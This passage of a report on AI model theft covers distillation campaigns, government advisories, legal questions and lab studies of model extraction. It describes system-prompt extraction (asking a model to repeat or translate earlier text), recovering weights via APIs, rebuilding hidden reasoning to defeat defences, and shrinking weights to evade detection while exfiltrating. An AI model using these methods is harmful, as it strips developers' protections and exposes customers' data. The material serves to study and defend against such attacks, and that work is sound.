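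Most of the detailed reports come from companies that sell protection, such as Google, Okta, Wiz and Sysdig. They have evidence that nobody else can see, but it comes mainly from their own customers and investigations, and they benefit if readers are worried. Their cases may also overlap. Kirk described an organisation with a bill of nearly $1 million in September and Google described one in November, but neither named it, so an outsider can't tell whether they are the same victim. The reports are good evidence that the trade exists and of how it works, but they aren't enough to estimate how many digital workers thieves use or copy in a year.

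## Usage logs and government advisories: imitation on a large scale

Unlike the private use of stolen weights, imitation leaves a record on the developer's servers, because the imitator has to query the original model and the servers log every request. In February 2026, three American developers described what they found in their logs.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly wanted examples of programming, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and such grades can be used to train another model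 even if it never copies Claude's text.

*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) says Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes a memo OpenAI sent to the House Select Committee on China. In the memo, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways" and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

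Anthropic's later figures were much higher. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba for May to July, and also named SenseTime and MiniMax. Either Alibaba's use grew enormously in the summer or Anthropic had missed a lot of it in June.

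| Company (its models) | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI (GLM) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The table does not work as a ranking because the periods differ too much. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day in July, more than five times its entire February total.

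Not every exchange produced a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba's engineers also used Claude as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The equivalent for Larkfield would be a rival that sold claims handling to insurers, secretly had Larkfield's handler do the work, and trained an imitation on the results. The insurers' files would also go to a company they had never hired. Some of the requests relayed to Claude contained internal company documents and working passwords.

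### Telling collection from heavy use

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer using an AI agent might get through in a few days. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, which is fewer than 860 per account, or about one every 100 seconds. A provider that looked at one account at a time could easily miss such a campaign.

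Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and near-identical requests. One typical request asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Such a request becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions another sign, a new account that reaches its maximum usage immediately rather than gradually. Larkfield could look at the mix of claims. An insurer's claims depend on what happens to its customers, with a rush of burst pipes after a frost, whereas someone copying the worker might send a suspiciously even sample of every type of claim.

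Some honest customers look much like distillers in usage logs. A company that tests AI models sends large batches of similar questions, and so does a large insurer working through a backlog. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its newer detection system below 0.1%, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). But suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a system that catches all 1,000 distillers will also flag about 1,000 innocent customers, so about half of the accounts it flags will be innocent.

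Identifying the company behind the accounts takes more evidence. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions, based on internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could compare the timing of the requests with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions but not the records behind them.

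The logs also don't reveal all imitation. Anthropic says the Chinese developers buy transcripts from resellers, some of which save their users' exchanges without permission. The original requests came from ordinary users for ordinary work, so pattern detection would not have flagged them. Resellers of stolen access can therefore sell training data as well as cheap answers.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

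Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the accusations official in a joint advisory in September. They named six companies that they say have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The table combines details from SecureWorld, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

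| Company (model improved) | American models targeted | Capabilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (R1, V3) | Versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, agents' use of software functions |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K2, K3) | 18 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 | Agents, coding, mathematics, vision |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service, agents' workflows |
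| MiniMax (M2) | Claude, Claude Code, Gemini | Reasoning, data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun (Step 4) | Claude, GPT-5 versions | Reasoning, coding, agents |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning |

Several of these capabilities are close to whole jobs. A company that improves its model's customer service by copying Claude may soon compete with the owners of digital customer service workers built on Claude.

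DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7, GPT-5, Grok 4 and most of the other models listed in the DeepSeek entry came out later, so they can only have helped to train updated versions of these two models. Of the American models named, only some of the GPT-4 versions were available early enough to have contributed to the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

The agencies also called the widely quoted $5.6 million cost of training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

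The Moonshot evidence also has a gap. The agencies say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of targeting Fable in July. Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published in September, discusses Claude Opus models and mentions neither Fable nor K3. The agencies may have better information, perhaps from intelligence sources, but they have not made it public.

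The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that this was an inference, made without direct evidence that the government ordered or coordinated anything. None of the press accounts mentions raw logs or training files that an outsider could examine. The agencies drew partly on the industry's disclosures, including the story about MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so the advisory is not entirely independent of Anthropic's claims.

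### Replies from China

None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed reported the story, and The Next Web got no response from any of the six named in September. The Chinese embassy in Washington, however, called the White House's accusations "pure slander" in April. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the advisory as an attack on China's development in AI.

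The fullest official reply is the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published in July after American officials had threatened sanctions. The ministry said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis. It pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, and to Chinese models that already lead the world in some respects. It also said the complaint was a double standard because many American companies distil Chinese models.

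The first argument is weak, because a developer that can redirect its collection within a day of a launch could also release an imitation quickly. A world-leading capability is better evidence of original work, since distillation alone should not put a student model ahead of its teacher. Whether there is a double standard depends on how the American companies got their answers. Many Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow wide use, and distilling a model with permission is different from distilling one through thousands of accounts opened under false names.

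### How much of a rival's ability came from the answers

Logs are good evidence that somebody collected answers, but much weaker evidence of how the answers were used. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used the answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic cannot observe Alibaba's training runs, but it may have learned what the answers were for from Alibaba's engineers, who also asked Claude for help with their internal systems.

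Even proof that a company trained on Claude's answers would not show how much they improved its model, and the volume of data is a poor guide. Frontier models learn from several trillion words, according to Toner (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, so ten billion tokens of answers would be well under 1% of the total. But late in training, developers rely on much smaller sets of carefully chosen examples. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 for one of the last stages of R1. At that stage, 150,000 good answers could make a real difference, while 150 million repetitive ones might add little. The obvious way to test this would be to train the same model twice, with and without the answers. Only the accused company could do that with its own model, though researchers can run smaller versions.

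Independent analysts are cautious about how much distillation explains. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies. But she thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason they could follow American developers so closely. She considered other factors, including their engineers' inventiveness, at least as important. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* favours sanctions but concludes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company. Neither source estimates the size of distillation's contribution.

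Official claims have become stronger since then. The three agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The committees had received classified briefings, and they and the agencies may know things that Toner, who relied on public information in April, did not. But the committees and agencies also wanted the government to act, and the public parts of their case deal much more with the collection than with its results.

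The White House itself has said the copies are inferior. In a memorandum of 23 April, quoted by Asia Times, Kratsios wrote that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". He also argued that better defences would undermine companies that build on "such fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios had a reason to play down the copies, since he wanted to discourage the companies making them and their customers. But DeepSeek also says its V4 model trails the leading models by three to six months. One would expect such a delay from an imitator, although Uren attributes some of DeepSeek's difficulties to a shortage of good chips.

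An inferior copy can still cost the original's owner money, as the imitation of Larkfield's handler did. Even if Kratsios is entirely right about performance, Larkfield still has reason to worry about its prices.

If Moonshot sometimes answered customers with Claude, Kimi's reputation may be partly due to Claude's answers, which also makes the copies harder to judge. Tests on published weights avoid this problem because the tester runs the model directly.

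### Theft, breach of contract or learning

The legal status of unauthorised distillation depends heavily on how the copyist got the answers, though officials often describe it all as theft. A rival that pays for Larkfield's answers under its own name has at most broken a contract by training on them. If it uses a false name, it has also practised deception and may have accessed a computer system without authorisation. If it uses a stolen API key, it is a thief in the ordinary sense, however the law treats the answers themselves.

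Academics often distil commercial models too, and Toner says most people accept this as long as the result does not compete with the original. A contract claim is hard to pursue against someone who signed up through a reseller under a false name, and harder still if that person is in China.

Trade secret law is an awkward fit for this kind of copying. A developer sells its model's answers to anyone who pays, which makes it hard to call them secret, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act permits reverse engineering. Hidden reasoning may be a stronger candidate, since providers try to keep it from customers. Toner suggests that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Just Security describes whether outputs collected on this scale can be trade secrets as a novel question, and thinks the law against unauthorised computer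 access may apply more directly. Copyright offers little help, because American law protects only human authorship.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, whose AI product answers doctors' clinical questions, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that someone at Pathway had used a medical professional's identification number to gain access to the product, then tried to trick it into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide its answers. OpenEvidence's claims included trade secret theft, breach of contract and unauthorised computer access.

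OpenEvidence was therefore trying to protect its wrapper more than its model's behaviour. Hidden instructions are easier to defend as a secret than answers that any doctor can read. An accused competitor can reply that asking a product questions is just reverse engineering, but that argument is much weaker if the competitor used somebody else's identity to gain access. Larkfield would be in a similar position if a rival posed as an insurer to extract its fraud checklists.

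Many people find it hard to sympathise with the developers, who trained their models on other people's writing. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security concedes that American developers scraped the internet in ways that may have broken websites' terms of service. But it argues that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that American courts can hold American developers responsible, and that the government has a security interest regardless of how the developers behaved.

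The security argument may justify government action, but it isn't a reason to treat learning from a book as fair and learning from a model's answers as unfair. The best distinction is probably how the material was obtained. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. If courts treated distillation the same way, they might allow training on answers but not fraud in obtaining them. Developers would then depend on contracts to stop competitors that pay for answers under their real names.

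### Bills and sanctions

The main bill on the subject is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April 2026. According to Just Security, the government would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities behind these campaigns, and would publish a list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add each one to the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. The president could also choose to freeze their property. The government would have to assess the role distillation plays in each company's development, which the public evidence does not show.

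The bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. Zhou found that, as of October, the government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. The April memorandum promised mainly to share information, help companies coordinate their defences and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Uren thought these steps reasonable but unlikely to stop the campaigns.

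Other proposals concern what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would apply a similar rule to the Defense Department and extend it to models substantially derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Neither proposal would stop a private insurer from using an imitation of Larkfield's handler.

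Zhipu's case suggests that adding a company to the Entity List would not be enough. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. About a year and a half later, Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over 17 days to the company. Listing makes advanced chips harder to buy, but it doesn't close a reseller's account or delete published weights that people have already downloaded.

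## Laboratory experiments on copying a model through its answers

Researchers who do the copying themselves can measure how much one model gains from another's answers, which can't be measured from usage logs. Some have tried to work out a model's weights from its answers, but this succeeds completely only with very simple models. Others have trained a second model to behave like the original. This works with language models too, although the imitation tends to be good at some tasks and poor at others.

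### Recovering the weights

Suppose Larkfield also sold a much simpler product, which takes the size of a claim and returns the chance that the claim is padded:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(wx + b)))

Here x is the claim in thousands of dollars, and w and b are two numbers that only Larkfield knows. The formula is easy to undo, because ln(p / (1 − p)) equals wx + b, where p is the chance. A rival submits a claim for $1,000 and gets back 11.9%, which converts to −2. A claim for $3,000 gets 50%, which converts to 0. So w + b = −2 and 3w + b = 0, which gives w = 1 and b = −3. These two queries give the rival a copy of the whole product that will agree with the original on every claim.

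A model of this type with d inputs has only d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 random queries are normally enough. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tested this on commercial services by attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied two models on Amazon's service with 650 and 1,485 queries, in under three minutes each. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, needed a different method, which took 1,150 and 4,013 queries to copy two trees on BigML's service. All four copies matched the originals on every test input. At BigML's prices, even the largest theft would have cost no more than about $20.

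The obvious defence is to return only a verdict, "padded" or "honest", without the percentage. Tramèr and colleagues could still make copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Honest insurers would also lose the percentage, which they might well use to decide which claims a person should check. A copied fraud detector could help dishonest claimants as well as competitors, because a claimant could rehearse a claim on it until the claim passed.

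Nobody can solve for all of a large language model's weights in this way, because it has billions of them and most of its calculations can't be reversed so easily. The last step before it chooses a token is an exception. By then the model has reduced the text to a list of h numbers, which it multiplies by a table of weights to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary. In large models, h is usually a few thousand, while l may be 100,000.

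Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the difference between those two sizes. In a tiny model with h = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, each query produces five scores, but all five come from the same two hidden numbers. Once an attacker has the scores from two different queries, every later set of scores is a mixture of the first two, so the attacker can tell that h is 2. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, queries stopped adding new information after about 2,048, the model's true width. The same calculation recovers the table of weights, except that its columns are scrambled in a way an outsider cannot fully undo.

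Commercial APIs did not return every score. OpenAI's returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the chances of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised four tokens at a time and compared them with a fifth that stayed the same, which let them work through the whole vocabulary. They extracted the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, for $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000 but did not do so.

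The last layer is a small part of each model. In the open model LLaMA 7B, for example, it has 4,096 × 32,000 weights, or about 131 million out of 7 billion, less than 2%. A thief can't run a model with only its last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the next layer and no immediate practical use for the one they had.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. Preventing customers from adjusting tokens' chances and receiving probabilities in the same request would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Removing the adjustments would stop it, but some customers use them to keep answers in a required format. Hiding the probabilities is not enough, because an attacker can keep raising a token's chances until the model picks it, and the increase needed reveals the token's score.

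### Training a student

An imitator starts with questions, which it can take from a public collection or have a model invent from a few samples. It sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out any that seem repetitive or wrong. It then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time. If the student gave the teacher's next token only a 10% chance, training adjusts the student's weights to raise that chance slightly. After thousands of answers, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written. The imitator then tests it on new questions.

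A developer that controls both models can also use on-policy distillation, in which the student attempts a task and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token of the attempt. *SWE-OPD* (2026) found that this worked better than copying the teacher's finished answers when both methods used the same unfiltered data. An imitator using an API that withholds those probabilities has to copy finished answers instead.

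Early imitations were less capable than they seemed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had posted online. Crowd workers, who did not know which model was which, rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitations did no better than the same models without the training, and sometimes worse. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one imitation gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

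Starting with a stronger student helped much more than adding conversations, as did training it on a narrower task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a student on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, its accuracy on such questions quickly approached ChatGPT's.

The narrow result is more worrying for Larkfield, because a rival wants only a claims handler. An insurer might also make the crowd workers' mistake and overrate a cheap imitation after reading a few of its letters. Larkfield would then have to cut its price to compete with a product that was worse than the insurer believed. An insurer that tested both handlers on old claims with known outcomes would be harder to fool.

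### Learning from a teacher's working

Many newer models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace shows the student the method as well as the result. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs how DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights on the 800,000 examples from a late stage of R1's training. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the students did better than the ordinary instruction-trained versions of the same models. Two of the largest also beat OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and maths, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

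DeepSeek was copying its own model and had the complete traces, which is about as easy as imitation gets. Even so, the smallest student copied some abilities much better than others. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) measured its score on a standard maths test at 81.4%, against R1's 91.6%. It scored 32.6% on harder physics, chemistry and maths problems, against R1's 87.1%, and 27.6% on coding, against R1's 74.9%.

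Imitators may need far fewer examples than DeepSeek used. *s1* (2025) selected 1,000 from a pool of 59,000. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) mentions an earlier project in which a student model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview after training on tens of thousands of traces.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore hide the full trace and show customers a summary. Zhang and colleagues tested this defence on GPT-5.4 mini. They used R1's traces, which anyone can read, to train a helper model to write a plausible trace from a question, a summary and a final answer. They then sent 10,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini for $173, had the helper fill in the missing traces, and trained two small student models on the result.

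| Student and test | Before training | Answers and summaries only | With reconstructed working | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 71.2% | 19.8% | 76.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and maths problems | 28.3% | 1.6% | 43.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, coding | 28.9% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 42.1% | 16.4% | 52.4% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science and maths problems | 16.6% | 5.5% | 19.9% | 85.1% |
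| Llama-3.1-8B, coding | 13.1% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 66.9% |

Reconstructed working made nearly useless training material useful, except in coding. But the students remained far behind GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen closed about a quarter of the gap in the first two tests, compared with the 80% assumed for the imitation of Larkfield's handler. With 15,000 questions it reached 80.8% in maths, closing almost half the gap. Some of the improvement probably came from R1, since Qwen scored 72.2%, 43.7% and 33.2% on the three tests after training only on R1's own traces. When Zhang and colleagues replaced R1 with a much weaker model, Qwen finished only two or three points above its starting scores in the first two tests, and below its starting score in coding. The experiment is good evidence that hiding the working doesn't stop imitation, but it doesn't show that $173 buys a close substitute for GPT-5.4 mini.

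Someone copying a model in practice would also keep training the copy. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many tries, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them more reliably.

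The researchers applied both steps to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, using a student model with 3 billion weights. A weak public model with no special training expanded the summaries into full working. The researchers also obtained the real hidden traces from Claude and GPT through a flaw that they reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students that had learned from the expanded summaries did about as well as those that had learned from the real traces. All the experiments involved maths and small students, so the results may not carry over to work like claims handling, where right answers are harder to check, although a rival insurer with years of settled claims could check them.

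### What transfers badly

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues had poor results in coding, probably because the helper had learned a mathematical style of working that didn't suit it. Students learn coding better from records of an agent at work, which include the files it opened and the commands it ran. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) collected more than 200,000 such records from two Chinese models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Training on them produced agents that fixed 61.7% of the software faults in one standard test, but only 36.8% in a harder one. The students probably also inherited their teachers' systematic mistakes.

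*SWE-OPD* used Qwen3.6-27B to train Qwen3.5-9B with only 5,000 coding tasks. The training improved the student, which could already solve 57.9% of the problems in the standard test. But one version of the training that helped this student made a larger one, GLM-4.5-Air, collapse, so an imitator with a good set of answers can still fail if it trains on them in the wrong way.

Facts seem to transfer less easily than skills. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) gave some teachers facts that the student lacked, and others a new way of combining facts that teacher and student already had. The student picked up the skill but not the facts, perhaps because it learned from its own attempts, which would rarely include a fact it didn't know. The 6,000 questions in the ChatGPT experiment did teach facts, but there the student read the teacher's answers directly. If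 much of the value of Larkfield's handler lies in what it remembers from ten years of claims, a rival would have to ask about all of it.

### Extracting the hidden instructions

A thief can also try to make the model reveal its instructions, for example by asking it to repeat or translate everything that came before the first question. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) lists several earlier studies that recovered hidden instructions through such conversations. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, counts these leaks among the top risks for applications built on language models, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026).

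The usual defence is to add an instruction telling the model to refuse to reveal its instructions. This costs almost nothing and rarely bothers honest customers. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that it greatly weakened every attack tested, and that the text still obtained mostly missed the core of the instructions. However, the attacks were not designed to get around a defence, so a persistent thief might do better.

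Another option is a filter such as AdvGuard, from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which checks each question before it reaches the model. It doesn't check the model's replies, so it can't detect whether a leak has already happened. It also doesn't cover attacks that arrive inside documents, which would be a serious gap for Larkfield, whose handler reads documents from strangers all day.

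*PSM* (2025) calls the hidden instructions the core intellectual property of many commercial AI products, and *D-Skill* (2026) offers some experimental support. It compared how a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and a weaker one, GPT-5.6 Luna, attempted the same tasks, and turned the differences into a written guide for Luna. In the tasks tested, the guide worked as well as changing a student model's weights. So text can hold a lot of what makes one agent better than another, though a guide written for Luna might help a different model less.

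Larkfield could measure how much its own instructions contribute by giving them to a rented model. If its own handler catches 20 padded claims in a sample, and a rented model catches 10 without the instructions and 18 with them, the instructions account for 8 of the handler's 10 extra catches.

### Answers that teach badly

Instead of hiding its working, an owner can try to make it harmful to learn from. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, introduced. The owner takes a small public model as a stand-in for the unknown student. It also makes a slightly damaged copy of the stand-in, with weights nudged in the direction that makes it worse at, say, maths. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the undamaged one does, training on that token would tend to push a student towards the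 same damage. The teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

exp((1/τ) log p + λΔ)

where p is the teacher's normal probability for the token and τ is the usual setting for randomness. Δ is the difference between the log-probabilities from the damaged and undamaged copies, divided by the size of the nudge, and λ sets the strength of the poison. Suppose the teacher gives one token 60% and another 40%, and Δ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. With τ and λ both set to 1, the second token's chance rises to 64%.

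In the original experiment, the teacher could still get 70% of its answers right while a student trained on its traces did worse than if it had never seen them. When Savani and colleagues instead made the teacher's choices more random, its accuracy had to fall to 20% before the traces did the same harm.

That student took every trace at face value. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, repeated the test with a student that estimated how useful each trace was and gave more weight to the better ones. It largely ignored, for instance, a trace that broke off to repeat the word "raiding" over and over. They also tried a cheaper defence, Product of Experts, in which the teacher favours tokens that a small model would also find likely. The results on grade-school maths were:

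| Defence | Teacher's score | Trusting student | Selective student | Time to generate an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | Normal |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9 times normal |
| Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6 times normal |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the selective student's score by only 5 points. The teacher also lost 5 points, so honest customers would get about 40% more wrong answers, and they would wait almost three times as long for each answer. Few insurers would accept a slower, less accurate claims handler to help Larkfield slow down a rival.

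Reinforcement learning also weakened the defence. Javaheri and colleagues trained students on traces with low, mild and high doses of poison. After reinforcement learning, the students given low and mild doses performed nearly as well as an unpoisoned one. Only the high dose did lasting harm to the student, but it also cut the teacher's own performance by 86%. Even the low dose cut the teacher's performance by 10%.

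Poisoned traces can also be unpleasant to read. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found broken grammar, nonsense words and endless repetition in traces from antidistillation sampling. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes models that reach the right answer but switch languages along the way. This would most hurt customers who need to check the reasoning, as an insurer's auditors might. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes rewriting the trace after the model has finished, which leaves the answers unchanged. This method worked against student models with up to 32 billion weights. But an imitator can discard any published trace and reconstruct the reasoning from the answer, as Zhang and colleagues did.

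Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to single answers can work well, because an honest researcher and an imitator may ask for the same proof. They see more promise in spotting related requests across many accounts, and in refusing all questions on a dangerous subject if few honest customers would miss it. The second defence is hardly an option for Larkfield, which has to answer questions about insurance claims.

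### Marks that reveal an imitation

An owner that can't prevent imitation may still be able to prove it by watermarking its model's text. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into a green list and a red list at each step, and makes the model slightly favour the green ones. Readers don't notice this preference, but a student model trained on enough of the text picks it up. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark that transfers in this way "radioactive".

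Suppose the lists are equal in size, and Larkfield checks 10,000 tokens from a rival's model. An unrelated model should choose about 5,000 green tokens. If each choice is independent, its chance of choosing 5,200 or more is about 1 in 30,000. Experiments have produced much stronger signals. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites probabilities below 1 in 10^30, even where the teacher was closed and the test questions differed from the training questions.

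Such a result would be evidence that a rival trained on the answers it collected, but it wouldn't show how much the rival gained. The watermark doesn't make the answers less useful for training. In *Watermark Basins* (2026), students of a watermarked 14-billion-weight teacher did as well at maths as a student of the unmarked version. Fewer of the watermarked teacher's traces passed a quality check, but the difference was at most 8 percentage points, so honest users would probably lose little.

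Fingerprints can take other forms. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) balances answer quality and strength of evidence better than red and green lists do. *Asking Back* (2026) gives the teacher a conversational habit instead of a preference for certain words. The habit passed from a Llama teacher to students from three unrelated model families, and by one measure a student showed it in 32% of answers, compared with 17.8% for the teacher. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) marks a student that receives only scores for its own work, which would matter if a rival used someone else's model as a grader.

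An imitator can weaken these marks in several ways. One is to mix in other data. According to *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), an owner who can only query the suspected model needs at least 10% of its training data to carry the watermark. Another is to reword the text, which Javaheri and colleagues say often removes subtle patterns. Imitators who reconstruct hidden working already rewrite most of what they collect, and Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a watermark would survive that. The mark in *Radioactive Feedback* remained detectable after further ordinary training of the student, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

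False accusations are also a risk, especially when the fingerprint is a conversational habit. *Asking Back* used raw models without assistant training as its students, because an ordinary assistant might already have had a similar habit. Text from popular models is also widespread online, so a developer might pick up traces of a watermark without querying the API of the model's owner. An owner who wants to accuse a rival would do well to have account records as well as the fingerprint.

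## Laboratory experiments on taking the weights themselves

A rival that trains on a worker's answers gets a different model, often a worse one. A thief who wants the original has to move its weights out of the owner's data centre, which is slow when the model is large. Researchers have tested how far a thief could shrink the files, how well an owner could slow or trace the theft, and whether special hardware can keep the weights unreadable.

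### Why size protects a model

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. Over an open connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 4.4 hours, but the owner would probably notice a server sending data at full speed for that long. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, copying would take 200 days.

A slower theft gives the owner more chances to catch it. If the chance of detection is p each day, the chance that the thief finishes in T days without being caught is

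(1 − p)^T

With a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief who needs 200 days to transfer the weights succeeds about 13% of the time. If the thief first makes the file 16 times smaller, the transfer takes 12.5 days and succeeds about 88% of the time.

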